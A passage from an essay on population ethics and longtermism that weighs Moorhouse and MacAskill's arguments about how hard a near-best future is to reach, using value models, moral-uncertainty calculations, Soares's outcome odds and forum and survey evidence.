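One problem comes from considering only the difference humanity makes. Suppose a coin toss has determined whether aliens elsewhere created 0 or 10 units of good, and humanity doesn't know the result. Humanity can add 5 units for certain, or take a gamble that adds 16 units if the aliens created nothing and adds nothing if they created 10.

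| Option | Universe's total if aliens created 0 | Universe's total if aliens created 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5 for certain | 5 | 15 |
| Take the gamble | 16 | 10 |

The gamble gives an even chance of 10 or 16 units, which is clearly better than an even chance of 5 or 15. But if 5 units already brings humanity close to its limit, a view about humanity's contribution ranks a certain contribution of 5 above the gamble. That ranking puts the prospect that is worse for the universe first, whatever your attitude to risk, which philosophers call a violation of *stochastic dominance*.

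Another problem is what Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale-tipping. A future with a million galaxies of bliss and a million galaxies of equally intense misery has a total value of zero, the same as extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star makes that future mostly great, even though a million galaxies are still full of misery.

In the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the commenter OscarD proposed a way to avoid scale-tipping. He would multiply people's average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. With a million good galaxies and a million bad ones, one more happy world barely changes the average, so the future's value stays close to zero. MacAskill agreed that this avoids scale-tipping and noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view.

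Using averages has its own problems. Suppose ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 10, and ten billion more with a wellbeing of 8 are added without affecting anyone else. The average falls to 9. If the population function has levelled off, the world is now 10% worse, even though everyone has an excellent life. Using averages also makes the value of creating someone depend on how well unrelated people are doing. Derek Parfit objected that we would then have to study the wellbeing of the ancient Egyptians before deciding whether to have children.

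The last problem is that if value has an upper limit but no lower one, a small chance of an extremely bad future can outweigh a large chance of utopia, and extinction may look safer than survival. Adding a lower limit doesn't help much. In a world already close to that limit, the view could accept a gamble with even odds of adding either vast further suffering or enough good to cancel out the bad already there.

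These are serious problems, but they don't settle the matter. Philosophers have proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy all of a short list of principles that nearly everyone finds obvious, so every theory has implications that look absurd. The linear view implies that we should accept near-certain extinction for a tiny chance of vast value. It also faces the worry about hell if bad futures can be worse than good ones are good. And it gives no clear answer if the universe is infinite, since adding to an infinite total leaves it infinite. Someone could reasonably find these problems worse than violating stochastic dominance in a case about distant aliens.

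Moorhouse and MacAskill show that easygoingness isn't a neutral starting point. If a theory has to give every future a number, only a particular and rather contrived one makes common-sense utopia nearly ideal. Many people have no theory that does this, and would decline to compare a wonderful world with one a billion times larger. Declining doesn't make them fussy, but it also doesn't show that the wonderful world is near the best.

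### What if value is a product of several factors?

A future could also fall short for reasons unrelated to galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value may be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A world of happy, free clones would then do badly because it lacks diversity, as would a world of happy, diverse drones because it lacks autonomy. They compare this to a person whose life is going well except for severe depression, and whose life may be closer to an average one than to the best.

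In their simplest version, each of N factors is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The average factor is 0.5, so the average value of the future is

0.5ᴺ.

With five factors, this is about 0.03, and fewer than one future in 1,000 scores above 0.5. Even a future that gets 0.8 on all five factors is worth only 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

These figures use a perfect future as the standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile, which scores only about 0.64 in this model. By that standard, a future counts as mostly great if it scores at least 0.32, and about 0.6% of futures do. That share is larger than under the perfect-future standard, but still very small.

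The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the following calculations show.

| Assumption about the five factors | Average value | Share of futures above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each between 0 and 1 | 0.03 | 0.08% |
| All equal to each other, between 0 and 1 | 0.17 | 13% |
| Independent, each between 0.8 and 1 | 0.59 | About 85% |

The model shows what follows if people are as likely to get important moral questions badly wrong as to get them right. Nobody has measured its factors, so it can't show that great futures are rare. An optimist who thinks wealth and freedom will keep each factor from falling too low can accept that the factors multiply and still expect a mostly-great future.

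The philosopher Carl Shulman suggested in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* that better reasoning, better bargaining and greater wealth might systematically lead people to get things right, so the factors would rise together. Moorhouse agreed that more correlation between the factors could greatly raise the expected value of the future, even if no single factor improved on average. But correlation alone leaves most futures poor. Even if all five factors always have the same value, half of all futures score below 0.5⁵, or about 0.03.

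Abundance and good institutions seem to improve many ordinary goods at once. Countries with high incomes and honest governments usually have better health, schools and safety, partly because the same taxes and courts support all of them. Factory farming is an exception, because animals' lives got worse while human lives improved. It is also hard to see how wealth would help anyone judge whether a trillion identical blissful lives are worth more than a million varied ones. On questions like that, the factors would move together if people who were good at answering one moral question were also good at answering the others. A single ruler or a single popular AI adviser could also make them move together, but they might all go badly rather than well.

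Shulman also pointed out that if value is extremely fragile, fixing any one factor achieves little because the others will still be wrong. MacAskill replied that this is true with 100 factors but perhaps not with five. The forecast also depends heavily on the number of factors. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* suggests that with hundreds of factors, the future might be expected to have only 10⁻²⁰ of the best possible value, and 67 factors would be enough for that. But dividing the same problem into more parts can produce an equally small number, so the estimate means little unless the factors are really separate.

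The same critic objects that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never give a future negative value. This is a real flaw, and allowing negative factors wouldn't fix it, because two of them would multiply to a positive number. A world that mistreated its digital minds and also punished its criminals savagely could then be rated as good. Bad things probably need a separate total, which makes the forecast for default futures worse than the product model implies.

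### What if you don't know which moral view is right?

Someone might give some credence to both linear and easygoing views. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem with the three utilitarian views that score common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. A person who thinks each is equally likely to be right could take the average:

(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.53.

Common-sense utopia would then be just above the threshold for a mostly-great future. (Moorhouse and MacAskill give 54%, but their numbers come to 53%.)

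This average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is implausible. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On the linear view, this made the best feasible future more than a billion times better. If the gap still counts the same as before, any given number of happy lives has less than a billionth of its former weight on that view. It would be absurd for a view on which scale matters to lose nearly all its influence because the universe turned out to be large.

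They suggest comparing the views in pairs. The linear view and the view with only an upper limit both count bad things in direct proportion, so it is natural to suppose that they agree about how bad the worst feasible future is. The linear view scores it at −1 and the other view at −10,000, so a unit on the second view must be worth only a ten-thousandth of a unit on the first. The third view has limits above and below. It agrees with the second about good futures, so its units are equally small. Common-sense utopia's share of the best feasible value is then

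(0.0001 + 0.00008 + 0.00008) / (1 + 0.0001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.00026.

Two of the three views still say that common-sense utopia is mostly great, but they now have almost no influence on the result.

The choice of method also affects which risks are worth taking. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safer option, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction, with a riskier one that gives a 70% chance of eutopia, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. If we count eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst, their example scores give these results:

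| What the three views have in common | Common-sense utopia | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Whatever each pair of views seems to agree on | 0.00026 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The person's moral beliefs are the same in every row, but the riskier option ranges from hundreds of times worse than extinction to ten times better than the safer option. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a fourth method, which gives each view an equal typical spread between good and bad outcomes, makes the two options about equally attractive, with the safer one slightly ahead.

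They favour the last two methods, which both give the linear view more weight than the simple average does, but they say they don't want to push strong conclusions. The extra weight is an argument for taking fussy views seriously even if you think those views are probably wrong. An optimist can fairly object to a method under which a view with a one-third chance of being right determines almost the whole result. Choosing how to compare moral theories relies on intuition at least as much as preferring common-sense utopia to a gamble does.

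### Can a small fraction of the best still be wonderful?

A chart in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* puts the present day and common-sense utopia close together near the bottom of the scale, far below near-best futures. But Moorhouse has warned that the joy and freedom in a future that scores close to zero would be as real as any other. On a scale that covers billions of galaxies, the difference between a world with poverty and war and one without them is too small to see, though it would matter more to most people than anything else on the chart.

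MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, explains the gap by comparing common-sense utopia to Cockaigne, a land in medieval myth where nobody grows old and there is always plenty to eat. A medieval peasant might think people in rich countries already live there, yet we can see much that is still wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people tend to believe one more improvement would make life nearly perfect, then raise their standards once they have it. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that common-sense utopia couldn't be much better, but it isn't evidence that the best future would be thousands of times better, since a person can keep finding things to improve in a life that already has most of the value it could have.

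Judging every society against an ideal may also seem dangerous. MacAskill shares this worry and notes that some utopian movements of the twentieth century did extraordinary harm. He thinks we should assume we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. He wants people to aim for *viatopia* instead of any particular ideal. This is his term for a state in which society can steer itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they are. Such a society would probably face little risk of catastrophe, let many moral views flourish and make major decisions carefully, and an easygoing liberal could want nearly all of this too.

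A related concern came from the reader who told Moorhouse that society is more like a ship already at sea than an expedition to an island. This reader leaned towards utilitarianism and accepted that the best futures are a narrow target. But since Moorhouse and MacAskill expect humanity to miss that target, the reader asked why people shouldn't look for a very good state of society that is easier to reach and hard to drift out of.

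Moorhouse hoped that both approaches would recommend similar things, such as preventing a few people from seizing power. The reader replied that the approaches sometimes conflict, and cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus's argument in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that the nearest improvement may lie in the opposite direction from the ideal. Settling permanently into a comfortable common-sense utopia could be an example. Someone with an easygoing view would have little reason to hesitate, while someone with a linear view might prefer to accept a less comfortable world for longer to keep the chance of a far better one.

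## What would each view predict if we could see how things turned out?

An easygoing liberal and a linear utilitarian can disagree about how good a society is while agreeing about everything that happens in it. We can explore how much of the debate is this kind of disagreement by imagining a machine that shows us a random sample of a hundred futures in which humanity survives, with more likely futures appearing more often. We can examine each future as closely as we like.

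| Viewer | What they expect to see | How they would score it |
|---|---|---|
| Easygoing optimist | In most futures people are rich, free and at peace, though their religions, governments and numbers vary a lot | Mostly above 0.5, whatever happens in distant galaxies |
| Believer in convergence | Societies that began with very different rulers and creeds end up wanting much the same things, some of them strange to us | Mostly near-best, including some that began as dictatorships |
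| Believer in bargaining | Many different communities exist side by side and have traded for what each wanted most | High where many groups shared power and nobody carried out threats, low elsewhere |
| Fussy pessimist | Many societies are pleasant, but they use the galaxies in many different ways | Mostly close to 0, with perhaps one or two near-best |

The easygoing optimist and the fussy pessimist might expect exactly the same hundred futures and disagree only about how good they are. The believer in convergence makes a riskier prediction, that the futures will resemble each other. Suppose the hundred futures fell into 20 equally common types, so different that no fussy view could count more than one type as near-best. Then at most five futures would be near-best, whichever fussy view was correct. If nearly all the futures were alike, the pessimist could still be right, since people might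 have agreed on a mistake, but she could no longer argue that people wouldn't agree.

Someone who believes in bargaining could check how much each group got of what it wanted. It would count against their view if groups with linear aims had gained almost nothing from trade, or if many threats had been carried out in the worlds with the most groups.

A random sample of a hundred futures could miss the ones that matter most. If one future in 100 is mostly great, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none. If one in 10,000 is the worst feasible future, there is a 99% chance that the sample misses it, although it could outweigh all the others on a view with no lower limit on how bad a future can be. Two people who studied the same hundred futures could therefore still disagree about whether the future is good in expectation.

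### Facts that watching would settle, and values that it wouldn't

If we could see how these futures turned out, we could check whether anyone still farmed animals, who owned the galaxies and what they did with them, and whether people who started with different values still held those values. Much of the case for optimism depends on facts like these. If most of the futures contained vast numbers of miserable digital workers, even an optimist with an undemanding standard for "very good" would have to abandon their view, because hardly anyone's standard is low enough to count such futures as very good.

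Even an observer who could inspect every circuit of a machine civilisation might not be able to tell whether it felt anything. In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, made a rough guess that if people built hundreds of superintelligent AI systems at random, fewer than 1% would be conscious. He was about 90% confident of this. Someone with another theory of consciousness could look at a galaxy full of such systems and conclude that a huge number of them were conscious, while Soares would think almost none were.

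Other disagreements would survive even if everyone agreed about who was conscious. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention digital beings that someone runs for a single task and then shuts down. Suppose a future contains a trillion of them, each with a short, happy life that has a total wellbeing of 1. The total view counts all of this wellbeing. A critical-level view counts only the amount by which each life exceeds some positive level, and subtracts any shortfall. If that level is 2, the two views give

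total view: 1 trillion × 1 = +1 trillion,

critical-level view: 1 trillion × (1 − 2) = −1 trillion.

Observers who agree about every second of these lives can disagree about whether the future is better than an empty one.

MacAskill faces a similar problem with gambles on a larger utopia. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online discussion, he thought it would be problematic to give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 10% chance of one 20 times the size, as a linear view recommends. But he also found the views that reject such gambles "really problematic" and had no view he was excited about. Seeing either utopia wouldn't help him decide, because he already knows what both contain.

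### Would the inhabitants know?

We could judge a future by asking the people who live in it. They know their own lives better than any outsider, and if most of them were miserable, that would be strong evidence against their future. Their contentment would be weaker evidence for it, because people judge their lives partly by what they have learned to expect.

The economist Amartya Sen gave an example from 1944, a year after the Bengal famine, when researchers asked widowed people near Calcutta about their health. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although the widows were generally worse off. Sen thought the women had come to accept their deprivation as normal.

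Suppose people report the gap between how well their lives go and how well they expect them to go. Someone whose life is at 50 and who expects 45 reports 5, and so does someone whose life is at 5 and who expects 0. Expectations can also rise as life improves, so people in a far better world than ours might report being no happier than we are. A survey of all hundred futures could get nearly identical answers whether the lives in them were very good or bad.

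A civilisation with advanced technology could also shape people's desires directly. A ruler might breed or edit subjects to love obeying, and a company might design workers who wanted only to work. Their satisfaction would show that the design had worked, but it would show that making them was a good idea only if getting what you want is good for you no matter why you want it. Some philosophers believe this, so the viewers would disagree about value here too.

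People have often failed to notice great wrongs even without such technology. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since farming began have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments or rigid castes, and that often even the victims did not see these as wrong.

If people knew about other ways of life and were free to leave, their contentment would be good evidence that most of them had very good lives. It would still be poor evidence that their world was near-best, since people don't miss experiences that nobody has thought of. A survey would also leave out anyone who couldn't answer it, such as farm animals, and everyone a larger or kinder civilisation would have created.

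### Would we know?

If we can't rely on the inhabitants, we could use our own reactions to what the machine showed us. To see how reliable those reactions would be, imagine showing the present to a devout French farmer from 1700. In his time about half of all children died before they grew up, and today about one in 25 does. He would probably be overjoyed by that, and by the food, the warm houses and the painless dentistry.

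He would also be appalled. Most of his descendants never go to Mass, blasphemy is legal, women vote, and men can marry men. Most French people today would say he was wrong about nearly all of this. But he might also be horrified by sheds where thousands of chickens never see daylight, or by missiles that can destroy a city within half an hour, and many people today would agree with him. He couldn't tell from his horror alone which changes were moral disasters and which were only unfamiliar.

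His joy at modern medicine deserves more trust than his horror at civil marriage, because it came from understanding what it is like to lose a child and didn't depend on his theology, as the horror did. Likewise, if we saw beings in agony in one of the hundred futures, we should take our horror seriously. Our disgust at people who had given up their bodies, or merged with their friends into a single mind, would be much weaker evidence that the future was bad.

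Our approval isn't reliable either. A voter in the *Discussion Thread* for the online debate that included MacAskill's symposium said that visions of the future that would have seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad today, and so felt uncomfortable doing more to shape the future than making sure there is one. Another participant called this self-defeating, because it suggests that the future will just be bad. But if people's values have improved since 1925, they may keep improving, and a future that looks bad to us could be better than anything we would have chosen.

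### Would people who had reflected for longer know?

People who had thought for a very long time, with all the facts and excellent AI advisers, would seem to be better judges than the inhabitants or us. But it is hard to choose which people. Forethought distinguishes three possibilities: beings with different preferences hardly ever converge; humans converge with each other but not with aliens or AI systems; or a large share of humans, aliens and AI systems all converge.

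Forethought thinks the middle possibility is less likely than people suppose, because any force strong enough to make humans converge on a very narrow target would probably also act on other minds. Soares's guesses fit the middle possibility better. He expected a world shaped by humanity's reflective values to be much better than one shaped by a random alien species, and the alien world to be much better than one shaped by AI with goals nobody intended.

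Judges from very different starting points could test this. If a Confucian, a Catholic, a utilitarian and an AI system all gave the hundred futures similar scores after reflecting separately, it would be hard to dismiss those scores as one group's prejudice. If each rated a different future highest, we would still have to choose whose scores to use.

Seeing how things turned out might even change the standard for judging a future. Forethought reports that MacAskill thinks his own reflective values are much more likely to give weight to what happens on a cosmic scale if there is broad convergence, and to be closer to present common sense if there is hardly any. If he saw a hundred futures with no sign of convergence, he would be less hopeful that people will agree on what is best, but he would also have a reason to rate a pleasant, ordinary future more highly.

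### What the published estimates measure

MacAskill has come closest to scoring the hundred futures, with an estimate of 5–10% of the achievable value. His estimate in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) was under 1%. He raised it to nearly 10% because of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly after studying them in more depth.

An estimate of 5–10% means the scores of the hundred futures should add up to between 5 and 10. Seven perfect futures and 93 worthless ones would give a total of 7, and so would a hundred futures that each scored 0.07. We can't tell from the estimate which pattern to expect, or how many of the futures would be very good in absolute terms.

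Soares instead gave rough odds, under several scenarios, for seven classes of outcome that he and his colleague Rob Bensinger had defined. The table shows two scenarios in which humans never build superintelligent AI or greatly enhance their own intelligence. In one, nobody from outside interferes. The other includes what Soares saw as an 80% chance that aliens, or AI systems built by aliens, eventually take over.

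| Outcome | Humans left alone | Including the risk from aliens |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia: at least 95% of potential value | 14% | 3% |
| Weak utopia: at least as good as a universe full of glorious human civilisations | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty good: at least as good as a universe full of fairly happy lives like those of 2022 | 3% | 21% |
| No worse than an empty universe, with much conscious life | 7% | 15% |
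| No worse than an empty universe, with little or no conscious life | 7% | 42% |
| Weak dystopia: worse than an empty universe | 1% | 3% |
| Strong dystopia: about as bad as possible | About 0 | About 0 |

Soares is a well-known pessimist about AI, but he gave humans on their own an 82% chance of some kind of utopia. He expected them to do fine unless something else destroyed them. He feared that AI with the wrong goals would turn the universe into a wasteland, but the optimists' claim about default futures doesn't cover that outcome.

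Soares's figures are also compatible with a very low score on MacAskill's scale. He guessed that humans without superintelligence would do orders of magnitude worse than humans with a superintelligence that shared their goals, so a future could count as a weak utopia in his table and still have less than 1% of the best feasible value. He called the numbers off-the-cuff and unstable, and they don't cover a world where humans build advanced AI and remain in charge.

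People sometimes treat votes in the Effective Altruism Forum's March 2025 Existential Choices debate as evidence about how good the future will be. In their post *Announcing*, the organisers asked users to place themselves on a line from "strong disagree" to "strong agree". The motion was that, for the next available person or donation, reducing the chance of extinction does more good than improving the futures in which we survive.

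People vote on this motion based on what they think they can change as well as what they expect. One user agreed slightly, mainly because she doubted that anyone could do much to improve futures in which humanity survives. Another thought that reducing extinction risk would only multiply the harm, because the far future looked bad on average. Someone who expects wonderful futures could vote the same way as someone who expects mediocre ones that nobody can improve.

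The voters didn't all mean the same thing by extinction either. A footnote counted any intelligent life from Earth as "us", so a world where AI had killed every human and carried on could count as survival. One voter ignored the footnote for this reason. During the symposium, Moorhouse put the chance of extinction this century, in the footnote's sense, at much less than 1%. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at roughly 1–5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for an AI pause, gave about a 90% chance that AI will wipe out the biosphere unless governments stop its development. These estimates concern how many futures remain, not how good those futures are.

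A motion in *Vote on our next debate week (CLOSED)*, a list of proposals from January 2026, would separate the camps better. The motion is that, if humanity avoids existential catastrophe, the vast majority of future value depends on whether humanity carries out a comprehensive process of reflection. An easygoing optimist would vote against it, while a fussy pessimist who believed in convergence under the right conditions would vote for it.

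The research group AI Impacts has surveyed far more people. It asks AI researchers to divide 100% among five long-run effects of advanced AI on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The figures here are from the 2023 survey, because AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the 2024 results as still to come. About 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least 5%. Between 38% and 51% of all respondents, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

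These answers include the chance that humanity doesn't survive, whereas humanity survives in all of the hundred futures. They also have no category for a future that is wonderful but only a thousandth as good as it could be. A linear utilitarian and an easygoing liberal could both tick "extremely good" for common-sense utopia. The survey therefore gives some support to the claim that advanced AI will probably do more good than harm, but very little evidence about whether the result would be near-best.

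### What could we see within a few decades?

We can't see how things will turn out, but some developments in the next few decades would favour one view or the other. For example, the share of their wealth that very rich people give away is easy to track.

The argument from abundance gains support if people give away a much larger share of their money as AI makes them richer, and loses support if that share stays as low as it is now, especially once money can buy much longer lives or other new luxuries. If donors switch causes when they learn that another does more good, rather than staying loyal to a favourite project, that would suggest that they want to promote the good *de dicto*, that is, whatever the good turns out to be.

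Meat consumption will help test the two views once substitutes cost less than farmed meat and taste the same. If people then stop buying farmed meat, the optimist was right that they wanted only the food, not the suffering. If they keep paying extra for meat from slaughtered animals, or if more governments ban the substitutes, the pessimist has the better explanation. But falling sales could mean only that cruelty had stopped being profitable. Stronger evidence of concern would be voters also closing the remaining farms, or protecting animals used in ways that have no cheap substitute.

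Optimists would gain support if people changed how they treat AI systems as the evidence about those systems' interests changed. For example, researchers might find good evidence of distress in a popular model, and its owner might withdraw or redesign it at real cost. Optimists would lose support if the owner merely trained the model to stop mentioning distress, or if lawmakers kept a ban on recognising AI sentience whatever scientists discovered. They would also lose support if people granted rights to charming chatbots despite strong evidence that the chatbots feel nothing, because people would then be responding to appearances. So far, companies have taken only cheap precautions, which don't test the optimists' view.

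Researchers could test convergence directly by giving people from different cultures months or years to reflect with AI advisers. They would need to use several advisers with different training and assign them at random. If two participants start at 20 and 80 on a 100-point scale and both end at 60 with the same adviser, they seem to have converged. But if two similar people both end at 30 with a different adviser, the advisers probably caused the agreement. Believers in convergence would expect people to end up at about the same place whichever adviser they have, while pessimists would expect them to stay apart or follow their advisers.

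The questions would have to be hard ones, such as how much variety matters compared with bliss, because agreement that poverty is bad wouldn't distinguish the camps. Researchers could also let participants spend real money before and after, to see whether they acted on their new views.

All of this evidence would be more useful if it arrived before anyone made lasting decisions. In the symposium, MacAskill said he thought it quite a bit more likely that some values or institutions will become permanent this century than that humanity will go extinct. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen leaned the other way, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. Forethought's provisional conditions for viatopia include keeping a wide variety of futures possible and letting better arguments win over time. If a few governments or companies claim most of the solar system before people have time to reflect,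 believers in convergence and believers in bargaining should both become less hopeful. An easygoing optimist would need to worry only if the new owners treated everyone else badly.
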